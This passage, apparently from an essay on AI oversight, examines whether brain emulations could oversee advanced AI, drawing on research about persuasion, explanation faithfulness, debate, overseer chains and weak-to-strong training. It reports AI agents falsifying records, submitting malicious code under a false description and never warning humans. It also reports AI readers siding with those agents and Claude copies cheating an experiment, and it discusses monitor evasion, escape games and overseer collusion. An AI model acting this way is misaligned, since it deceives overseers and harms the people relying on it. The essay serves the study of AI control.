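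Their understanding of what had happened changed a great deal as they got more data. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. They didn't learn until their third visit that agents had falsified records, because an earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. They also couldn't question the main model involved or rerun its decisions, since OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

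The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and described the code as temporary network diagnostics. The AI reader that wrote this up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

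About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the readers. METR saw no sign that the readers were lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

This is some of the best evidence for using an emulation for this job, although only by analogy. METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes, and an emulation would be a human-like researcher with more time. A person reading without a break would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, while the emulated engineer, running 100 times faster, would need an hour and a half. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would still take her nearly three months if they were all that long. She would also have less reason than another copy of the same AI to take the agents' side. But she could not have recovered missing data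 or rerun a deactivated model.

### When the AI persuades its reader

Anything the AI writes could influence the engineer, including its chain of thought and code comments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people on how persuasive current models are. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

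The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, but false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also very poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

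An overseer with a human mind would probably share this weakness to some degree. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and an expert who can check the AI's claims should be harder to mislead. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But the engineer would face a more capable AI than the ones in these experiments, and might spend subjective years reading what it wrote.

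Her speed would offer some protection. If she ran 100 times faster than a human, a one-second reply from the AI would seem to her to take 100 seconds, about as long as the debaters took. The company could also limit the AI to 50 words at a time. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it doesn't show how much either would help alone. A strict length limit would also stop an honest AI from explaining a complicated decision.

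To weaken any persuasive effect the AI had on the emulated engineer, the company could have her stop reading its output and wait ten months of her time, about three days of real time, before she gave her verdict. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The plan assumes that persuasion would fade in her as it does in other people, and that the company could delay its decision. She might also forget some of what she had correctly learned.

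A restored earlier copy would be useful mainly as a comparison. The AI's argument could persuade her too, so the company should give her the code and the independent logs but none of the AI's own words. If she rejects the change and the copy who read the argument approves it, the company knows that the argument caused the disagreement. It doesn't yet know which copy is right, because the argument may have been good. The company could then ask the persuaded copy which facts changed her mind, and have the restored copy check them without seeing the argument.

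## Turning an AI's reasoning into explanations that people can check

Suppose the emulated engineer has compared the logs, the chain of thought and the internal states, and now understands why the AI is seeking the remote connection. The operators don't understand this yet, and they have 20 minutes to accept or reject the change, too little time to follow her full analysis.

### What to keep and what to drop

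Her report has to include everything that could change the operators' decision and nothing else, in concepts they already have or can quickly learn. She can leave out nearly all of the 40,000 lines of code, and three points might be enough: the job doesn't need the connection, the connection stays open afterwards, and the AI's internal states suggest concealment.

She could still mislead the operators without writing a false sentence. If she reports that the word "secretly" appeared in the AI's internal states, but not that it also appears during one in five harmless file operations, they will take it too seriously. She should keep the full analysis so that the operators or another overseer can ask about anything she left out.

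A good translation of an AI's reasoning has to give people the right expectations about what the system will do next, and familiar words can mislead them too. For example, people might be told that "the AI wants to keep its access" when it may only have picked up a habit of leaving connections open. If it wants access, it will probably look for another way in after the operators block this one, but a habit would not make it do so.

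### Plausible and faithful explanations

Even a careful reader often can't tell whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the system will behave in similar cases, as a faithful one should.

They tried this on 18 AI models with 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

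score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the operators could predict the grid AI's choices 70 per cent of the time without the engineer's explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation would score 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men. Someone who saw only the first answer could not have known that the model would break its stated principle.

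The models' own explanations were more useful for prediction than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The emulated engineer's explanations might be less useful than the AI's own, because she would also be an outsider, although she could examine the AI's internal states and rerun its decisions. She should probably treat the AI's own account as evidence and test it, rather than ignore it because the AI might be lying.

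*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a similar test, in which two models' ordinary explanations did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that different tasks may explain why its results conflict with Mayne and colleagues'. Most of their questions listed a few facts about a patient, employee or customer, and an AI's reasons for changing a power grid would probably be much harder to state.

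Explanations may also raise people's confidence more than their understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant, and some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading one.

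*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that more fluent wording did not necessarily help an AI judge predict a model's answers. Among explanations based on the parts of a text that had influenced the model, those that gave the most influential sentence helped most. The study was small and used an old model, but it suggests that the company should not judge the engineer's explanations by how clear the operators find them. By analogy, the engineer might do better to show the operators the decisive line of code than to improve her wording.

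Asking an AI to explain itself can also change what it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves, and cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. The engineer avoids this problem if she works from recordings without questioning the AI. But prediction tests are limited even for her explanations, because operators who predict the AI's ordinary behaviour perfectly might still be wrong about the one occasion when it betrays them.

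### What the AI knows and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, the video looks just as good. The AI must in some sense know about the fake, because it predicted the video correctly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get the AI to report what it knows.

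Its developers could train an extra part of the network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

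They disagree only when people would be fooled, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. If people make mistakes in the simple cases, training will even favour the human simulator, which copies those mistakes.

The developers could try to favour the translator by penalising complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator also becomes more complex as the AI's concepts diverge from human ones, with no obvious upper limit. At some point the human simulator would be simpler.

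An honest engineer would solve part of this problem, because she understands the question, wants to answer it truthfully, and isn't being trained to match people's answers. If she knows the diamond is gone, she will say so even if the video looks fine.

But she first has to learn what the AI's internal patterns mean, and the same problem can arise there. If she learned to sense sabotage from recordings that researchers had labelled, she may recognise only the kinds of sabotage that those researchers could. She would then sincerely report what a well-informed person would believe, and neither she nor the operators would notice when that belief was wrong.

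A trustworthy emulation could instead study the AI as a scientist would. Christiano and colleagues consider a very similar plan, in which AI assistants help people do science, and they assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. They still expect the plan to fail in the worst case, because training a network might produce some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than science would need. For example, building a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more work than building one that only predicts the shape. The emulation is roughly the honest assistant they assumed, so their objection applies to her too.

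Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that people could learn what the AI knows without rediscovering it, by studying the finished model and looking for the parts that correspond to familiar things. The right match might "click into place" after perhaps a few years. They didn't expect anyone to have time for this, but the engineer, running 100 times faster than a human, would live through three years in 11 days. She would still need a way to tell whether the match was right, because a wrong one could also seem to click if it fitted every case that people could verify.

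### Concepts that people don't have

Christiano and colleagues also worry that the model that makes the best predictions might contain nothing that matches a human concept such as "diamond" or "robber". Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores what happens when one mind's concepts are far beyond another's. It includes short imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might serve us.

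In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp the idea of an anteater farm. In another, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives.

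Conitzer's argument is about directing a superintelligent AI, and he explicitly sets brain emulation aside. But if the AI's ideas are as far beyond human ones as he imagines, the emulated engineer would not understand them just by thinking faster. The company could perhaps enlarge her mind until she understood the AI, but she would then be unable to explain it to ordinary people, just as the humans in the memoir understood the disease but could not explain it to the ants.

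Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not get that far ahead, and that perhaps a very talented person could almost understand any one of its ideas after a lifetime of study. The engineer would then be close to an ideal interpreter, since she could spend 80 years on a subject in under ten months. Conitzer is doubtful, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That example is also somewhat reassuring, because engineers use quantum physics to build working lasers and can tell a customer what a laser will do.

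People can often judge a plan by its consequences when they can't follow the reasoning behind it. In the vault example, they could reject the plan once they learned that the diamond would be gone, without understanding how the thief fooled the camera. Similarly, suppose the grid AI proposes rerouting power because of a pattern in thousands of readings that has no name in any human language. The engineer might be able to tell the operators that the change makes a blackout less likely but leaves a hospital with one supply line instead of two. The operators can understand both effects and may well reject the change.

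This works only if the engineer can predict the effects and there are words for the important ones. The ants would have understood a warning about one anteater, but a list of consequences in their own terms would have left out the farm because they had no word for it.

### Relying on experts

People already rely on experts who use concepts they don't understand. A patient who can't read a scan accepts her doctor's word that it shows a tumour. She believes this testimony because of who gives it, whereas an explanation she could check would let her judge for herself whether the scan shows one.

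A talk on the FAR.AI website, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, sets a much higher standard for AI. The speaker hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, they can trace it back to a context in which a human fully understood why it was correct. Most human experts could not meet this standard. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten the argument, and they may trust those concepts because of experience rather than proof. If the company ignored everything that the operators couldn't check, it would lose a lot of good advice.

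However, patients can see whether treatment works, ask another doctor for a second opinion, and complain to a board whose members understand medicine. Operators have far fewer ways to check the engineer's testimony. If they reject a change because she warns that it would let the AI take control next year, nobody finds out whether she was right. A copy of her can't give an independent second opinion, and if she alone has spent ten subjective years learning the AI's concepts, nobody else is qualified to examine her. The AI might also study her in order to mislead her, a problem doctors don't face with diseases.

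The company could provide some of the missing support by emulating two unrelated people, having them learn the AI's concepts separately, and comparing their reports before they talk to each other. It could also ask them for predictions that it can test within days, such as what the AI will do in a simulator if someone removes one of its instructions. A long run of correct predictions would give the operators good reason to take their explanations seriously, though it would be weaker evidence about a plot that might take a year to unfold.

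### One flawed step in 10,000

Operators who can't understand an AI's whole argument can still check parts of it instead of taking the AI's word. Suppose the AI defends a new grid design with a 10,000-step argument in which every step must be correct, but exactly one is flawed. If the operators check 100 steps at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to check 9,500. But if a critic points to the flawed step, they need to check only that one.

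Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) having AI systems criticize each other. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. The company could also have two emulations debate an explanation, or have the engineer challenge the AI directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might work. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The program's author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a standard library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without understanding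 the rest of the program.

A critic who always knew which half of an argument contained the flaw could narrow 10,000 steps down to a single step in 14 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate the judge has to inspect to reach the right decision, and concludes that it can be very little. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), several experimental studies have found some evidence that debate helps certain weaker language models check the work of others. This evidence applies to human operators only by analogy.

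### When nobody can find the flaw

All of this assumes the critic can find the flaw. When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

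Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that mathematicians can prove is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, but they found they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

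In their method, the debater chooses a relevant-sounding claim that would have about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the conclusion were false, assumes it, and repeats. After ten such claims about a false conclusion, the debater has probably assumed about five falsehoods without knowing which claims are false.

An honest critic of the 10,000-step argument may therefore be able to say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not easily tell the two critics apart.

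A trusted emulation could help here. If the engineer can tell that the conclusion is false, and she has a record of raising few false alarms, her objection gives the operators some evidence against the argument even when she can't find the faulty step. But they are then relying on her testimony again, whereas debate was attractive because it might work even if nobody trusted either side.

### Arguments that can survive a mistake

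One theoretical answer is to make the AI write out its entire argument in a form that people can judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out for people can be far too long to produce, even when the version an AI could judge is quite short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead require the prover to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error so well that even the prover can't find it.

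As a tradeoff, some correct arguments lose. The prover needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts, and some true claims may have no such argument. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. The researchers corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

Li and colleagues offer a guarantee for each individual question. In their protocol, a critic can reject an argument for being too sensitive to small mistakes. Otherwise, the critic picks part of the argument at random, using probabilities calculated from its structure, and the debate moves to that part.

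In one of their examples, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the AI says that 66 of them do, but the claim is false. The AI must then be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. Ten independent checks would find one about 94 per cent of the time. If the AI says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The critic can reject that argument as too sensitive. The 10,000-step chain is even more sensitive, because every step has to be right.

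Dividing the parts into smaller parts makes errors harder to catch. If a false claim has a one-in-four chance of exposure at each of five levels, a single debate has only about a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching it, and a 95 per cent chance would take roughly 3,100 debates. An argument that divides into 99 at every level has 9.5 billion smallest parts, so this is still far fewer debates than there are parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only question human judges and can't examine how they reach their answers.

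This helps the engineer because the critic needs to know only how the parts of the argument fit together, not which part is wrong. She could therefore challenge an AI that knew far more than she did. But someone would still have to judge the smallest part correctly at the end, so the AI's claims must eventually break down into parts that people understand.

The company could require arguments of this kind. The AI would have to support its design with many separate tests instead of one chain of 10,000 steps, so that the case for the design would survive if a few tests were wrong. Long chains are risky even when everyone is honest. If each step had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of being right, all 10,000 would be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Under this rule, the company would sometimes reject a good design because the only argument for it was too delicate to check.

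## Chains of overseers between humans and much more capable AI

If the power company enlarges the emulated engineer's mind so that she can follow the AI, she may no longer be able to explain it to the operators. The company could instead put several emulations between the operators and the AI, each a little more capable than the last. The operators would check the first, an ordinary emulation. Each emulation would then check the next, up to one capable enough to check the AI.

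### Armstrong's chain and Bostrom's stages

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a chain of AIs in a paper that the AI Alignment Forum dates to 2007. In *Chaining God*, a summary he posted to a mailing list, Armstrong (2008) admits that it seems ridiculous for limited humans to guide a supremely intelligent AI. He argues that this can still work if the AI itself and a series of gradually lesser intelligences check the AI's trustworthiness at each step. The top AI would work out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people would judge whether they could accept them. In a seminar abstract, he claimed that an incremental approach reduces the hard problem of making AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

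LessWrong's short encyclopedia entry *AGI chaining* describes the drawbacks of such a chain. Each AI could improve only as far as its creator could still understand it, and supervision at every level would slow development. The chain would also learn only from the values people have now, and Armstrong thinks it is unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future.

In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, engineers enhance emulations in stages, and the less enhanced ones supervise the more enhanced ones. He presents this as a way to keep the emulations' own motives sound as they become more capable. Using the most enhanced emulation to oversee a separate AI would add a link to his chain.

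In the power company's case, engineers might enlarge one copy's working memory by a fifth and leave another copy from the same saved state unchanged. The unchanged copy would then help to test the enhanced one, and any consistent difference between them would come from the enhancement. If the enhanced copy passed, she would help to test the next one.

These emulations should explain things to one another better than a series of unrelated AIs would. An enhanced copy remembers losing track of long arguments, so she has a good idea of what her former self needs to hear. But nobody knows how far engineers could enhance a human mind in small steps. Some improvements might come only in jumps, such as a new sense for an AI's internal states, which an overseer either has or lacks.

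The last gap in the chain, between the top emulation and the AI, may be the widest, because the emulation is still a modified human and the AI may not resemble a brain at all. Adding emulations lower in the chain would not narrow it.

### How many links to use

A link holds if the lower overseer judges the higher one correctly and the higher one gives an honest account. If a chain has five links that fail independently, and each holds with probability 0.95, the whole chain holds with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. For the whole chain to hold with probability 0.95, each link would have to hold with probability of about 0.99.

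The links may not fail independently. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies AI training on answers assembled from smaller answers, uses a general rule that the chance of at least one error is no lower than the largest single error rate and no higher than the sum of them all. If five links each fail 5 per cent of the time, the chain therefore holds between 75 and 95 per cent of the time. It holds most often if all the links fail on the same occasions, but that is less reassuring if the AI can choose to act when they fail.

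Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes the chain safer only if the risk of each step falls faster than the step's size. If halving a step halves its risk, two small steps are about as dangerous as one large one, but if halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, they are about half as dangerous. Each link also adds risks that don't depend on the size of the step. For example, the enhancement may have damaged the emulation's character in a way the tests missed, or somebody may have tampered with her.

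The table combines the two kinds of risk, using invented figures. A single step across the whole gap has a 50 per cent chance of failing because of its size, and this risk is proportional to the square of the step's size. Each link adds a fixed risk of 3 percentage points.

| Links | Chance that each link fails | Chance that all links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 76% |
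| 4 | 6.1% | 78% |
| 5 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 70% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 53% |

After the fourth link, each further one adds more risk than it removes. If better tests cut the fixed risk to 1 percentage point, the best number of links would be seven, and the chain would hold about 87 per cent of the time. On these figures, the company would do better to spend money on testing its overseers than on adding more of them.

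A chain can also lose information on the way down. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that in a stack of AI judges, where each sees only the text that the previous one passes on, later judges can't have finer information than earlier ones. The operators are the last judges in the company's chain, so if the second-highest emulation leaves out a crucial detail, nobody below her can recover it. Even if each retelling kept 90 per cent of what mattered, only 59 per cent would survive five retellings. The company should therefore let every overseer open the original logs and recordings, even if she can follow only parts of them.

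### Four games between overseers and their opponents

Nobody can test a chain of emulations yet, so the nearest evidence comes from AI models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different ability play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain an opponent called "Houdini". They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. They compared each model's skill at the game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

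The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final opponent were 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer. The estimate assumes the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
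| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about the same | 9.4% |

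The figure for debate is no better than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap widens.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. The models played only single steps, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for whole chains. The models' general ratings also spanned only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers ran most of the experiments in early 2025, with models that are now far behind the best.

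The sabotage game is the closest to the engineer's work. More capable models succeeded more often because they produced working sabotage more often. Their working sabotage was no more likely to get past the auditor than a weaker model's. This is mildly encouraging for the engineer, but the sabotage only had to pass automated tests and was often obvious to humans, while real attacks can be spread across many files.

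The theory behind these estimates applies to emulations better than the scores do. Suppose that skill at the game rises at the same rate as general ability, and that an overseer and an equally capable opponent are evenly matched. The overseer then has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of success at even a tiny step, and every step in the chain must succeed. Covering a gap of 400 points in one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while covering it in five steps succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

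If the overseer would beat an equally capable opponent 100 times for every loss, a single step across a gap of 800 points succeeds half the time, while a chain of five steps across the same gap succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. A chain is therefore worth building only if the overseer has a large advantage over an equally capable opponent.

The power company could give her an advantage over a more enhanced emulation by letting her test it from saved states, without letting it do the same to her. If the company limits such tests because they wrong the emulations, she loses some of this advantage, and the chain may need to be shorter.

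The company would also have to rely on the chain again each time it installed a more capable AI. Engels and colleagues point out that if one failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. A chain that works 77 per cent of the time would work three times in a row only 46 per cent of the time.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's answers

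Overseers might train the next mind in the chain as well as inspect it. In 2023, a team at OpenAI studied this with AI models, using a weak model to stand for human trainers and a strong one for a superhuman AI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

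gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the training has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. That rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from its teacher's. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when they had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what an AI has to learn about human values.

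The researchers also tried a chain in which each model trained a somewhat larger one. Adding two intermediate models helped considerably with chess puzzles, where one large step had worked badly. It helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences, where even small steps had gone poorly. This fits the arithmetic of the links, since smaller steps help only if the size of the gap causes the problem.

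Burns and colleagues say that overseeing a superhuman AI could be harder than these tests. GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, so the weak teacher only had to bring out what the model had learned. Nobody has written superhuman examples for a future AI to read. An AI that knows people well might also copy its trainers' mistakes more easily.

Later work has achieved higher scores, but mostly over small gaps. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 97 per cent in five more days. Their best method recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system.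 Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore its teacher.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the models Claude had developed them on. This result covers one fairly short step. Companies may not be close to relying on a chain of such steps, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

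### A hundred copies and two opinions

The company could try to strengthen each link by having a hundred copies of the engineer vote. But they would make many of the same mistakes. If *n* overseers' errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average judgement is only as precise as that of this many independent overseers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

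With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is two. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The correlation would probably be much closer to 1 for fresh copies reading the same documents, and might be lower for copies who had worked apart for years.

AI judges show the same effect. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51, and a hostile AI would look for such cases.

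A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

The company might therefore let any single overseer halt a change until somebody investigates her objection. That would protect a lone dissenter, but it would cause more false alarms. If ten independent overseers each objected to 2 per cent of safe changes, together they would delay about 18 per cent of them.

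### Emulating different people

Emulations of three different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would count as 2.1 independent overseers, slightly more than the hundred copies, and would cost far less to run. But how low the correlation would be is hard to know.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) offers a rough analogy for how emulated overseers might share errors. Two AI judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Across different models, the average was 0.24, so well over half of the correlation remained. Emulations of different people would share ordinary human biases. If one company had scanned them all and used the same model of a synapse, they might also share technical faults, so a second company should build some of the overseers.

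Choosing the best performers could also reduce the variety among emulations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike if the models were accurate or came from the same developer. Emulations' errors could also become more alike if engineers gave them all the same enhancements and kept only those who did best on the same tests.

Similarity causes another problem in a chain, because AI judges tend to favour models like themselves. In one example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had done better, scoring 51 per cent against the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

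Each emulation in the chain is designed to resemble the one she checks. This helps her understand that emulation, but it may also make her too ready to approve. The company could alternate between emulations of two people, so that an ordinary emulation of a safety inspector checks an enhanced emulation of an engineer, while an ordinary emulation of the engineer helps interpret the enhanced one. The weak-to-strong experiments offer some support for mixing emulations this way. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weak teacher when the two were less alike.

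A different person may sometimes be as useful a checker as a more capable one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), one model's answers to a broad multiple-choice exam were checked as well by a model of the same size from another family as by a much stronger model. The stronger model was the better checker on open trivia questions, where it helped to know facts that the answering model lacked. By analogy, an unenhanced inspector could catch a careless assumption in the engineer's report, but would be less help with an idea that neither of them understood. If the company only needs to catch careless assumptions, it can avoid the risks of enhancing the inspector.

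### When the overseers side with one another

Overseers could also agree to mislead the people they serve. They might have decent motives, such as believing that the operators are about to cause a disaster, or they might resent what the company has done to them. Value drift could also leave the enhanced emulations with values closer to one another's than to the operators'.

Copies of one person could do this without communicating. If the engineer decides that the operators must not learn something, she can expect another copy with the same evidence to decide the same, so the company could record every message between the copies and find no evidence of coordination.

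A group of different people would find it harder to keep such a secret than copies of one person would. If ten overseers must all stay silent, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one refuses. Ten copies of one person would probably all refuse or all agree, so the chance of any refusal stays close to 10 per cent.

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a worrying analogy, because METR found hardly any that had considered warning a human and none that tried. The agents were not emulations, and conscientious people might have behaved better, but people in groups often stay silent too.

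A chain is especially vulnerable to collusion because two neighbouring overseers can cut off everyone below them from the operators. If the third emulation conceals something and the second covers for her, the first and the operators receive a false report. Every overseer should therefore be able to contact the operators directly.

The company could also ask a trusted overseer to propose a pact to the others and see who reports it. The others' suspicion that they are being tested would help. This would work best near the bottom of the chain, because higher up the operators and the trusted overseer would have to fool overseers cleverer than themselves.

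## Whether emulations could be ready in time

The power company could not build any of these chains today, because nobody has faithfully emulated a worm, let alone an engineer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires a whole-brain emulation to include at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons and to produce its behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. A program that produces the same behaviour in some other way counts as a simulation.

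### What researchers have mapped and modelled

The table gives a leading result for each species. A "map" here is a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

| Species | Neurons | Mapped | Modelled | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten worms | 136 neurons in a simulated body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | A female's whole brain and a male's whole central nervous system | More than 127,000 neurons, each very simplified | Which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
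| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 3,000 neurons of the brainstem | How different cells respond to the position of the eyes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, partly traced | About 52,000 detailed neurons of visual cortex | How cells respond to moving stripes |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, barely traced | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring | Little, since the main aim was to see whether a supercomputer could run it |

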